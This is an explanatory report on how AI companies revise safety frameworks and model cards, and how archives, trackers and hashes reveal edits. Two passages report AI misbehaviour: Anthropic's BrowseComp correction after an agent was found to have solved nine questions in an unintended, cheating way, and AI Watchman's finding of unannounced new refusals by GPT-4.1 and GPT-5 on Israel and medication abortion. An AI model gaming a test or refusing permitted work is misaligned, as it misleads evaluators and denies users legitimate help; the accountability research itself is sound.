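Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the coders and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

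Almost all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings both depend on that distinction. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, compared with 58% under the final codes. The overall result therefore holds when the coder changes, but a difference of a few percentage points could come from the choice of coder.

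Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. All of the models came from one family developed by Anthropic, which made 165 of the 392 changes. The study would be more convincing if independent people, or at least another company's model, repeated the coding, which they could do because the data and instructions are public.

The result also depends on how finely the study divides commitments. Suppose a policy promises outside tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The company later makes all three optional but announces only the change to biological tests. A coder who treats the promise as one commitment might call the change announced, which makes the rate of silent changes 0%. Treating it as three commitments gives one announced change and two silent ones, a rate of 67%. When Zhu counted a whole section as announced if the company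 had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The rate counts every change equally, however much it matters. If two companies each drop a promise to pause development and make a small change to their reporting schedule, one could announce only the dropped promise and the other only the schedule change, and both would have a rate of 50%. The rate is therefore better suited to judging how complete an account is than how much a company concealed.

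The sample covers only eight accounts from six companies. Zhu gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69% for the strict rate, but this interval treats the 392 changes as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. One pair is incomplete because Naver, a South Korean technology company, published only a summary of its first framework in English. Leaving Naver out does not change the strict rate.

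Finally, nobody has applied the same method to other kinds of document, such as bank policies, privacy policies or aviation manuals, so it isn't known whether 64% is unusually high. Most organisations may describe their revisions just as badly.

### A second look at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined some of the same revisions with a different method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see which edits lowered a score.

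In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations to "may notify". Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor its models after release, including attempted misuse and further testing, but replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and removed their numerical benchmarks. It also began to take into account how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

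By Zhu's count, xAI weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments between February and August 2025, but it also strengthened 10 and added seven. For Google DeepMind, Zhu counted 17 weakenings, seven strengthenings and eight additions. Tables that list only the edits that lowered a score omit these improvements and so give too bleak a picture of both companies. The counts do support the criticism about disclosure, since xAI explained none of its changes and Google DeepMind did not fully announce any of its 17 weakenings.

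However, the studies are not independent, because Zhu used several of the earlier study's examples to decide how to apply the codes. The two studies' agreement on those examples therefore doesn't confirm the coding.

### The review behind the headlines

By July 2026, leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The public-radio story was about the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

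The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the pledges had been made to depend on what competitors did. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check the weakening itself against the companies' documents.

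The index's reviewers objected to what the companies had changed, and none of its 37 indicators is devoted to how companies disclose revisions, so the index does not support saying that the changes were made "quietly". The grades also don't measure whether a company's commitments became stronger or weaker. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index that criticised it for weakening its pledge.

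Zhu's coding better shows how openly companies disclosed their retreats. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026. OpenAI stated in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Meta listed its change from "Do not release". But Google DeepMind fully announced none of the weakenings in the revision that added its allowance for competitors' models.

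An older change is the clearest example of a commitment being quietly weakened. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. In October 2024, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

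## How model cards lose their link to the model they describe

A safety framework sets out what a company will do, whereas a model card mostly reports tests the company has already run. Zhu excluded model cards and system cards from the study because they "report point-in-time implementation", so the silent revision rate for system cards is unknown.

A model card can mislead readers in two ways. A company can edit the card while the model stays the same, as it can with a framework. It can also change the model without updating the card, so a card that was accurate becomes wrong.

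### What ties a card to a model

Suppose a model card contains this passage: "On 5 March we tested the 1 March version with web search switched off, and it refused 190 of 200 dangerous requests. We released it on 10 March." The passage ties the result to a model version, a test date, a test set-up and a release date.

The version matters because companies often serve a series of models under one name. A *snapshot* is a fixed copy of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias*, such as gpt-5, is a name the company can redirect to a newer snapshot at any time. If the card gives only the alias, a reader in June can't tell whether the 190 refusals came from the model now in use.

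The test date shows which versions of the test and of rival models the company used, and comparing it with the release date shows whether the company ran the test before releasing the model. The test set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for one test. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who tried to reproduce the result with the original limit might have got a lower score and blamed the model.

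### When the card changes and the model does not

Anthropic made a more important correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cover is dated 17 February, and the changelog has a 6 March entry about BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved system for detecting cheating had found nine more questions that a single agent had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the highest single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The score for several agents working together also fell, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

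The entry gives the old and new scores, the sections affected and the reason, so a reader can understand the correction without the earlier file. Nine answers account for 0.71 percentage points, which implies a test of about 1,270 questions, a figure anyone can check against the benchmark's real size. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not rerun the single-agent test and had rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so scores for other single-agent configurations could still include answers of the same kind.

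The old score had already spread by then. The web version of a rival's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), compares Google's 85.9% on BrowseComp with the old 74.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Google labelled its results "as of February 2026", so the Sonnet figure was right for its date, and the correction is too small to affect the ranking. But a larger correction could as easily fail to reach the people who had copied the original number.

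Some of Anthropic's changelog entries are trivial. In October 2025, the company corrected the first author of a paper cited in a footnote to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other entries mix trivial and important changes. In the changelog for the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) listed American spellings alongside a change to how its safeguards on frontier AI development behaved. It also reported updating the descriptions of those safeguards "throughout the system card", but readers need an earlier copy to compare the descriptions in full.

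ConductAtlas (2026), an outside tracker, compared copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 model card from 8 and 14 July and counted 251 changed sentences. Many of the changes were to formatting, and none appeared to alter the safety findings. ConductAtlas dated the update to 14 July, but the two copies alone show only that Anthropic replaced the file at some point in those six days. Anthropic's changelog for the model helped to date the edit, with an entry for 10 July.

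Google tells readers much less about changes to its cards. The PDF version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a warning that the company may update cards "from time-to-time", but no changelog. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, has one date and one link for each recent card, and no earlier versions. Every date is labelled "Updated", even 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the day the model came out, so a reader can't tell from the index whether Google has edited a card since publishing it.

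The PDF and web versions of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card also differ slightly. Both give February 2026 as the publication date, but only the web version lists Gemini Enterprise as a place where customers can use the model. Google may have edited one of them later, or they may have differed from the start.

Google's cards also depend on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the previous model's card for known limitations and acceptable use. That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers them in turn to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Google edited the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, the information for all three models would change, but the dates beside the newer two cards could stay the same.

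### When the model changes and the card does not

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied undisclosed changes to AI systems after release. A "silent update", unlike a silent revision, changes the product. A company can make one by replacing the model's weights, editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), adjusting a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model. Any of these changes can make a published test result out of date.

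Researchers found that the name deepseek-chat had pointed to ten documented releases in turn over 19 months. DeepSeek recorded these in its release notes, so the changes were not silent. But a card for the first release would not have described any of the later ones, and a customer who kept using the same name would have received a new model with each release.

All nine developers in the study offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. OpenAI's 40-page GPT-5 card has detailed safety scores for models it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not specify in the card which snapshot it had tested, so anyone who wanted to repeat the tests would have to guess which one to use.

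Anthropic was the only developer that named the snapshot it had tested, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Anthropic stated in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it had evaluated the final released snapshot, but some of the results for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a risk, but some of the reported results therefore come from versions that customers do not use.

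Even when a snapshot is named, outsiders have to trust the developer, because none of the nine developers gave them a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the card. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. Outsiders could also rerun the published tests and look for differences, but six of the nine developers had terms of use that prohibited or might discourage this.

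The study had only one scorer, although a co-author audited the evidence. It also covered only public information, so a developer with complete internal records could still score zero.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a broader survey, found that companies were disclosing less than before. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The two averages are not directly comparable because more than half of the indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 over the same period, so a company could still score well on the revised indicators.

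Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies had a changelog for their model, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. None of the 100 indicators covers edits to the card itself. Only four companies, which did not include Google, had tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

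On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google DeepMind gave the previous generation of Deep Think its own card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). For the February update, it published *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, coding and science but contains no safety results and does not name the underlying model.

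The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google had published those the previous November in *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When The Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to release.

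A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the model card, Google DeepMind reported a "full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro (focusing on Deep Think mode)". The model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels but, like Gemini 3 Pro, had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project inferred from the card that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it, and during that time the company pointed to tests of the older one.

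| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 | Fact | Google's announcement, with the score verified by the test's organisers |
| Google's evaluation document for the update had no safety results | Fact | The document itself |
| Google ran additional safety tests on the update | Google's statement | The spokesperson's second reply |
| Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode | Google's statement | The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
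| The 12 February update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inference | The new card and the jump in scores |
| Users had an unannounced model for seven days | Inference | True only if the previous claim is true |

The inference is plausible because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so a new underlying model would explain most of the jump. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* and DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* both treat it as established that the update used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's product page, now called *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, currently describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro", but Google could have switched models after 12 February. The spokesperson's first reply also contradicts the inference. A snapshot identifier in the February evaluation document would probably have settled the question.

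Noam Brown of OpenAI and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether Deep Think needed its own tests if it did use the old model. Brown argued that any model can do better with more computing power, so companies should allow for this when they first test it. Mowshowitz replied that Google's method needed separate tests if it was better than what outsiders could build themselves, and that otherwise Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar method at the start. On either view, the card for Gemini 3 Pro needed to make clear how much computing power its safety tests had allowed for.

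By November 2026, Google's index still had no entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Someone looking for its safety results would have to know to open the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which does not mention the 12 February release.

### Complete histories on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, solves part of this problem. It keeps each model's weights in a *repository*, a folder with a stored history, and the card is a text file in the same folder. Each time someone saves a change, the site stores a *commit*, which records the altered files, the time, the user and the user's short message. Visitors can compare old versions of the card with the current one, as on the AI Impacts wiki. They can also see which weights were in the folder with each version, which a changelog in a PDF cannot show.

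But the history has the same weakness as the wiki's log, because it doesn't mark which changes matter. The user who lowered a safety score may have written only "Update README.md" to describe the change. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) found that documentation made up 53.6% of the changes to recent models on Hugging Face. An important edit to a new card can therefore be hard to find among the routine ones.

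Developers also replace the weights without changing the model's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 524,419 changes to weight files across 52,227 models, about ten per model, compared with an average of four changes to documentation. Many of the weight changes may have been harmless, such as conversions to another file format. But developers marked only 3,471 changes with a version identifier in the model's name, so most users would have had to read the history to find the rest.

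A complete history is also of limited use if the card said little to begin with. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers filled them in very unevenly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when people adapted an existing model, the new card was on average about half as long as the original's and more often showed signs of automatic generation.

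*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a card with a version history that labels each change as major or minor and lists the parts of the system it affects. In its example, an AI health assistant, version 1.2 only makes the assistant respond faster, while version 1.3 strengthens the safeguards against medical disinformation disguised as questions about pop culture. The descriptions make the difference clear, but both changes are labeled "minor", so a reader who looked only for major changes would miss the stronger safeguards. The example's history also skips from version 1.0 to 1.2.

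Abraham and Bucknall would leave less to the developer's judgement. Their proposal would require a new evaluation when a model's test results shift enough, and updated documentation when its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift measurably. The developer would also have to log every change to components such as the system prompt and safety filters. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so regulators would still have to set the actual ones.

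## How web archives and trackers catch edits

Outsiders could compare the old and new versions of the policies and model cards in the previous sections because someone had saved the old ones. When the company had not saved them, the copies usually came from a web archive, which stores other people's pages, or from a tracker, which repeatedly fetches the same few pages and compares the texts.

Journalists have used web archives to catch edits for years. According to *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023), reporters used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to investigate changes to the website of Blake Masters, a 2022 US Senate candidate. His campaign had removed references to earlier statements on abortion and the 2020 election.

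### From crawl to replay

A web archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that works through a queue of addresses. The crawler requests each page and saves the server's response to a file, usually in the WARC format, which stores the content with the request, the response headers and details of the capture. It then adds any new links on the page to the queue. Users can also start a capture themselves. For example, the Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" feature copies a page and its images as soon as someone submits the address.

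The archive labels each capture with the time it was taken. The Wayback Machine includes this label in the capture's address, where 20190725212938 means 21:29:38 GMT on 25 July 2019. Unlike a "last updated" line, the label is outside the publisher's control.

An archive replays a capture by rebuilding the page from stored pieces. Aturban, Klein and colleagues found a median of 32 embedded pieces per page, such as images and style sheets (*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, 2023). The archive rewrites the page's links so these pieces come from its own collection instead of the live site, and usually adds a banner with the date. If it has no copy of a piece from the time of the capture, it uses the one closest in time.

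### Asking for a page as of a date

Most public archives support Memento, a standard for requesting a page as it was at a given time. The reader's software sends the address and the preferred date, and the archive returns a copy with its capture time. The archive can also list every copy of the page it holds. Other services merge the lists from several archives, so a reader may find a page that is missing from the Wayback Machine in another archive.

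The standard doesn't specify which copy to return, and archives commonly return the nearest one, even if it was captured after the requested date. Suppose an archive copied the invented policy on outside testing on 3 May, when it read "will", and on 24 May, when it read "may". A reader who asks for the policy as of 20 May will get the 24 May copy, although the company might not have changed the wording until 23 May. Anyone quoting an archived policy should therefore give the capture time as well as the date they requested.

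Some archives save pages only on demand, so they have no copy of a page that nobody thought to save. Perma.cc, which Harvard runs, stores the pages that its users submit. This suits people who cite documents, because they can save the exact page they have just read. *Robust Links*, an approach that Macgregor and Davidson describe, involves archiving a page when someone cites it and adding information to the link so that readers can reach both the live page and the copy. If the journalist who reported the company's promise in March had used a robust link, a reader in June could have found the original "will" in seconds.

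### Dating an edit between two captures

Two captures limit when an edit could have been made. In the invented example, the company must have changed "will" to "may" between 3 and 24 May. If it had dated the new version 1 May, the first capture would show that the old wording was still online two days later. If it released an untested model on 10 June, the captures would show that the edit came before the release. If it released the model on 15 May, they couldn't show which rule was in force that day.

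The gap between the captures before and after an edit is often longer than the average capture rate suggests, because an edit is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If captures arrive at random about once a month, an edit comes on average a month after the previous capture and a month before the next, so the gap around it averages two months.

A gap between captures can also hide more than one edit. A company could change "will" to "may", release its model and change the word back before the next capture, and the two captures would match.

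An apparent edit can also be an error. Aturban and colleagues note that a server can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one other visitors get. Zhang found that an automated request may also get a bot check instead of the page. It is therefore worth checking several captures, preferably from more than one archive, before accusing a company of deleting a commitment.

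### Versions that nobody captured

The chance of missing a version altogether depends on how long it was online and how often archives copied the page. Suppose that captures arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ per day, and that a version lasts $d$ days. Divide the $d$ days into $n$ very short slices. The chance that no capture falls in a given slice is about $1 - rd/n$, so the chance that none falls in any of them is

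$$\left(1 - \frac{rd}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-rd}$$

as the slices become shorter. With one capture every 30 days, a version that lasts three days is missed with probability $e^{-3/30}$, or about 90%.

Trackers usually check at fixed times. If every check works, a tracker that checks every 12 hours catches every version that lasts at least 12 hours. It misses a version that lasts $h$ hours, where $h < 12$, with probability $1 - h/12$.

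| Time online | Random, once a month | Random, once a week | Random, twice a day | Fixed, twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Over 99% | 98% | 78% | 75% |
| 1 day | 97% | 87% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 days | 90% | 65% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 7 days | 79% | 37% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| 30 days | 37% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 0% |

For catching short-lived versions, how often a tracker checks a page matters much more than whether it checks on a fixed schedule. A tracker that checked once every 30 days would still miss 90% of three-day versions.

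Lifland's original 90th percentile for the arrival of superhuman coders was online for only four days, so random monthly captures would have missed it about 88% of the time. AI 2027 attracted a lot of attention, so archives probably copied its pages more than once a month, but a little-known forecaster's blog might be captured only every few months.

Archives don't capture pages at random. In 2011, researchers at Old Dominion University found that archives copied addresses from popular sources more often, and copied only 14.6% of addresses at least once a month. People also tend to save a page once it is in the news, which may be after the publisher has changed it. When captures bunch together like this, they miss more versions than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

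### What a replayed page can get wrong

A replayed page can combine pieces that were never online together. In *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014) examined a weather page captured on 9 December 2004. The archive had captured one of the page's advertising images almost two months earlier and had no copy of one icon. The researchers developed a way to judge from the available dates whether each piece existed in that form when the archive captured the main page. For some pieces the answer was a clear yes or no, but for others it was only probable or impossible to determine.

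This problem is common. According to *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), at most 38.7% of archived pages were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Using several archives to fill gaps made pages slightly more complete but less consistent.

The risk for safety policies is lower than these figures suggest, because a policy's wording is usually in a single file. A framework published as a PDF has no separate pieces to mix up. The risk is greater when a page loads its text separately, because the text may come from a different day than the one shown in the banner.

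Aturban and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use hashes to check that an archived page had stayed the same. An unchanged file should always give the same hash. They downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 422 days, and each time computed a combined hash for the page and its pieces. More than 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time.

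Most of the causes they describe are innocent. One archived government page included a script that chose its header image at random from three wildlife and landscape pictures. In another case, the researchers changed an archived page by opening it. The page, from 2014, lacked an image, so the archive fetched the image from the live web, and the next day the page included a picture captured in 2017. Software updates can also change how an archived page appears. The Wayback Machine failed to replay CNN's home page properly for about four years, although it had stored the necessary files.

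A changed hash is therefore poor evidence that anyone has altered an archived policy. The 88% figure is not a rate of tampering, and it is a poor guide to how often the words on a page change. The original WARC files would be easier to compare, but archives rarely let outsiders download them. Readers can instead download the policy themselves and put a trusted timestamp on that file.

More worryingly, someone could deliberately change how an archived page appears. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017) that the owners of certain web domains could change what people saw when they opened some Wayback Machine captures, although the stored data stayed the same. To demonstrate this, they bought a lapsed domain that Reuters had used in 2011, altered the appearance of an archived Reuters page from that year, and then disabled the attack. The Internet Archive responded by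 telling browsers not to load certain outside content, which blocked one of the three types of attack. It also began showing when each part of a page was captured, so that experts could spot parts that didn't belong.

Those fixes did not solve the problem everywhere. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) reported that researchers could change how captures of their own websites appeared in seven of eight archives, and that all eight were vulnerable to at least one kind of attack. This matters for accountability because the owner of the original site may have both the best opportunity and the strongest motive to alter a capture. Saving a policy in two archives helps only if neither copy depends on material that the company still controls. A plain PDF is safer in this respect than a web page full of scripts.

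### When the archive changes its own copies

None of these attacks changes the archive's stored data, but an archive's operator can. The operator of archive.today, an on-demand archive unconnected with the Internet Archive, appears to have done so. In January 2026, the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to stop linking to archive.today when, on 18 February, they found evidence that some archived pages had been altered. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reported that the operator had replaced one of their own aliases in these pages with the blog owner's name. heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* described this as an apparent attempt to discredit the blogger.

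Two days later, English Wikipedia's editors decided to remove their links to archive.today. The encyclopedia had used the site almost 700,000 times, and the main objection to removing the links was that some sources survived nowhere else. One editor also argued that a single personal dispute was weak evidence about the rest of the collection. It is weak evidence of how many pages the operator changed, but readers have no easy way to tell which ones. An archive.today copy can still be a useful lead, but anyone accusing a company of breaking a promise should look for a second copy elsewhere.

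### Sites that block archives

Archives also depend on the sites they copy. A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore that file, but the publisher can also refuse their requests. Archives sometimes hide copies they already have, too. For example, Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that anyone who looks up the Des Moines Register, an Iowa newspaper, in the Wayback Machine gets a message that the address has been excluded. Volunteers track such cases in Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*.

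Many more news publishers have begun to restrict the Internet Archive since 2025 because they fear AI companies will use its copies as training data. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, found 241 news sites with restrictions in January 2026 and 382 in May, 342 of them local. Part of the increase came from checking additional sites. The count includes sites that list a crawler the Wayback Machine doesn't use, according to its director, Mark Graham. It therefore measures attempts to block the Archive, some of which may have failed.

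The same confusion also affects the widely repeated count of 23 major publications that block "ia_archiverbot", which appears in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use that crawler either. The New York Times has gone further than robots.txt, with restrictions that began in late 2025 and that Graham described as a "hard block". The Guardian limited the Archive's access without cutting it off, and Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

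The Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always follow robots.txt. But it seems to respect at least some of the new restrictions, including those of El País and Le Monde, according to heise's *Fighting AI training*.

The publishers have some grounds for concern, because a 2023 Washington Post analysis cited by The Next Web found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. But no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and Graham says the Archive limits bulk downloads.

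Blocking also removes a check on publishers. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes how the New York Times replaced a passage in an article about choosing death as a solution to debt. The article kept its original date and didn't mention the change, but earlier copies in the Wayback Machine revealed it. A similar edit to a Times article today would be harder to detect.

When news sites block web archives, the record of AI forecasts mainly loses interviews and opinion pieces, because executives often make their predictions in the press. Companies publish their safety policies on their own sites, and they could block archives there too. Blocking would probably attract more attention than a quiet change of wording, but outsiders would still lack the old text unless someone else had saved it.

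### Archived pages in court

US courts often accept archived pages as evidence, but generally expect someone to vouch for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court allowed Wayback Machine screenshots after an Internet Archive office manager had testified about how it captures and stores pages. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute about an online auction, the trial judge had accepted an archived copy of the auction's terms without such testimony. A different appeals court ruled this a mistake because people could reasonably question a private archive's accuracy.

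Litigants can usually deal with this by asking the Internet Archive for a standard written statement. The statement confirms only that a printout matches the Archive's records. The litigant must still persuade the court that the page was online in that form on the day in question, which can require captures from both before and after that day.

Someone may also dispute that an archived copy is genuine. In April 2018, the US television host Joy-Ann Reid responded to old posts from her blog by claiming that someone had tampered with the blog or with the Internet Archive's copies. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that the Archive's case would have been stronger if an independent service had been checking the posts for changes.

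### Trackers that compare the texts

An archive keeps the versions of a page, but someone still has to compare them to find the edits. A tracker does this automatically for a chosen list of pages. Open Terms Archive has tracked generative-AI companies this way since 11 November 2025. Its collection covers 56 documents from 12 services, and its software checks each one twice a day.

The software extracts the terms from the page, converts them to plain text and saves a new version if the text has changed. This avoids most of the false alarms that menus and advertisements would cause. But if a company redesigns its site, the software may no longer find the terms. Volunteers then have to repair the settings, and the project asks visitors to help. Until someone repairs them, the twice-daily checks will miss any changes to the terms on that page.

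The choice of pages and location also limits what the tracker can find. The collection covers how companies regulate the use of their products, so it is better suited to finding changes in usage policies than in safety frameworks. A server in Bremen fetches the English-language terms that apply in the European Union, so the tracker could miss an edit that appears only in the American version. The project also asks for donations, and versions it failed to capture during a funding lapse could be permanently missing from the record.

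The Midas Project's Watchtower focuses more directly on AI safety. Gallagher explains that it tracks both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Finding violations requires human judgement. Comparing versions of xAI's policy would not have caught its release of Grok Code Fast 1, for example, because the text hadn't changed. The Midas Project also asks companies for explanations, as it did with Google over Gemini 3 Deep Think. It is openly critical of the companies it monitors, so readers should treat its descriptions of their motives as arguments and check the policy wording for themselves.

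The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative has done similar work on US government websites for longer. Academics and volunteers founded it after the 2016 presidential election because they expected the new administration to remove environmental information. The group used software to compare versions of tens of thousands of federal web pages, and people then read the flagged changes to decide which mattered.

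The group also counted words in archived copies of environmental agencies' pages, and estimated that use of "climate change" fell by 38% between 2016 and 2020. Word counts can reveal a pattern across thousands of pages, but they would miss a change from "will" to "may" in a single commitment. The initiative's human reviewers would catch it, but their work depends on volunteers and grants. An AI model could now do much of the first reading cheaply, although Zhu's experience suggests that a person should check its judgements about what a company disclosed.

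### Watching the model instead of the page

A company can also change how its product behaves without editing any page. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to look for such changes. Every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics, and records which requests the models refuse. It always uses the same version of each article, so Wikipedia edits can't affect the results.

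On average, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of requests. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more articles related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. Neither change had been announced. The researchers suggest the changes may be linked to news at the time, such as a Texas bill on abortion pills, but present these links only as starting points for further investigation.

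Some refusals were unrelated to the topic. In the first test of GPT-4.1, 103 of the 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. From 15 August, the researchers shortened those articles and tried again, so results from before and after that date aren't fully comparable. But a second attempt should reduce refusals, so it probably doesn't explain the increase for Israel. The software identifies refusals by searching for phrases from the first round of answers, so it could miss refusals that are worded differently.

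Each round takes about ten days, so the system can date a change only roughly. It also can't show whether the company changed its policy, a filter or the model itself. DeepSeek's results come from the alias deepseek-chat, so a sudden change may mean only that DeepSeek has pointed the alias to a new release.

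## How hashes, timestamps and public logs fix a text in time

When the operator of archive.today altered stored pages, readers had no easy way to tell which ones had changed. If an outsider had kept a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of each stored file, comparing these with hashes of the current files would have revealed every alteration. Hashes take little computation and are very reliable, but alone they don't show when someone wrote a text, whether anyone else saw it, or how many contradictory texts the same person had withheld.

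### Version histories in Git

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control program. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, shows that each commit, or saved change, is a few lines of text. These lines contain a hash that identifies the saved files, the previous commit's hash, the names of the author and of whoever saved the change, two dates and a message. Git hashes this text and uses the result as the commit's name.

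Each commit contains the previous one's hash, so editing an old version changes the hashes of all the later ones. Suppose a company keeps the invented policy on outside testing in Git. The March commit has the original promise that a laboratory "will" test each model, the April commit corrects a typo, and the May commit changes "will" to "may". If the company later puts "may" into the March version, that commit gets a new hash. The April commit still contains the old hash, so the company has to rewrite it too, and then the May one. A journalist who had written down the May commit's original hash would find that it didn't match the new one.

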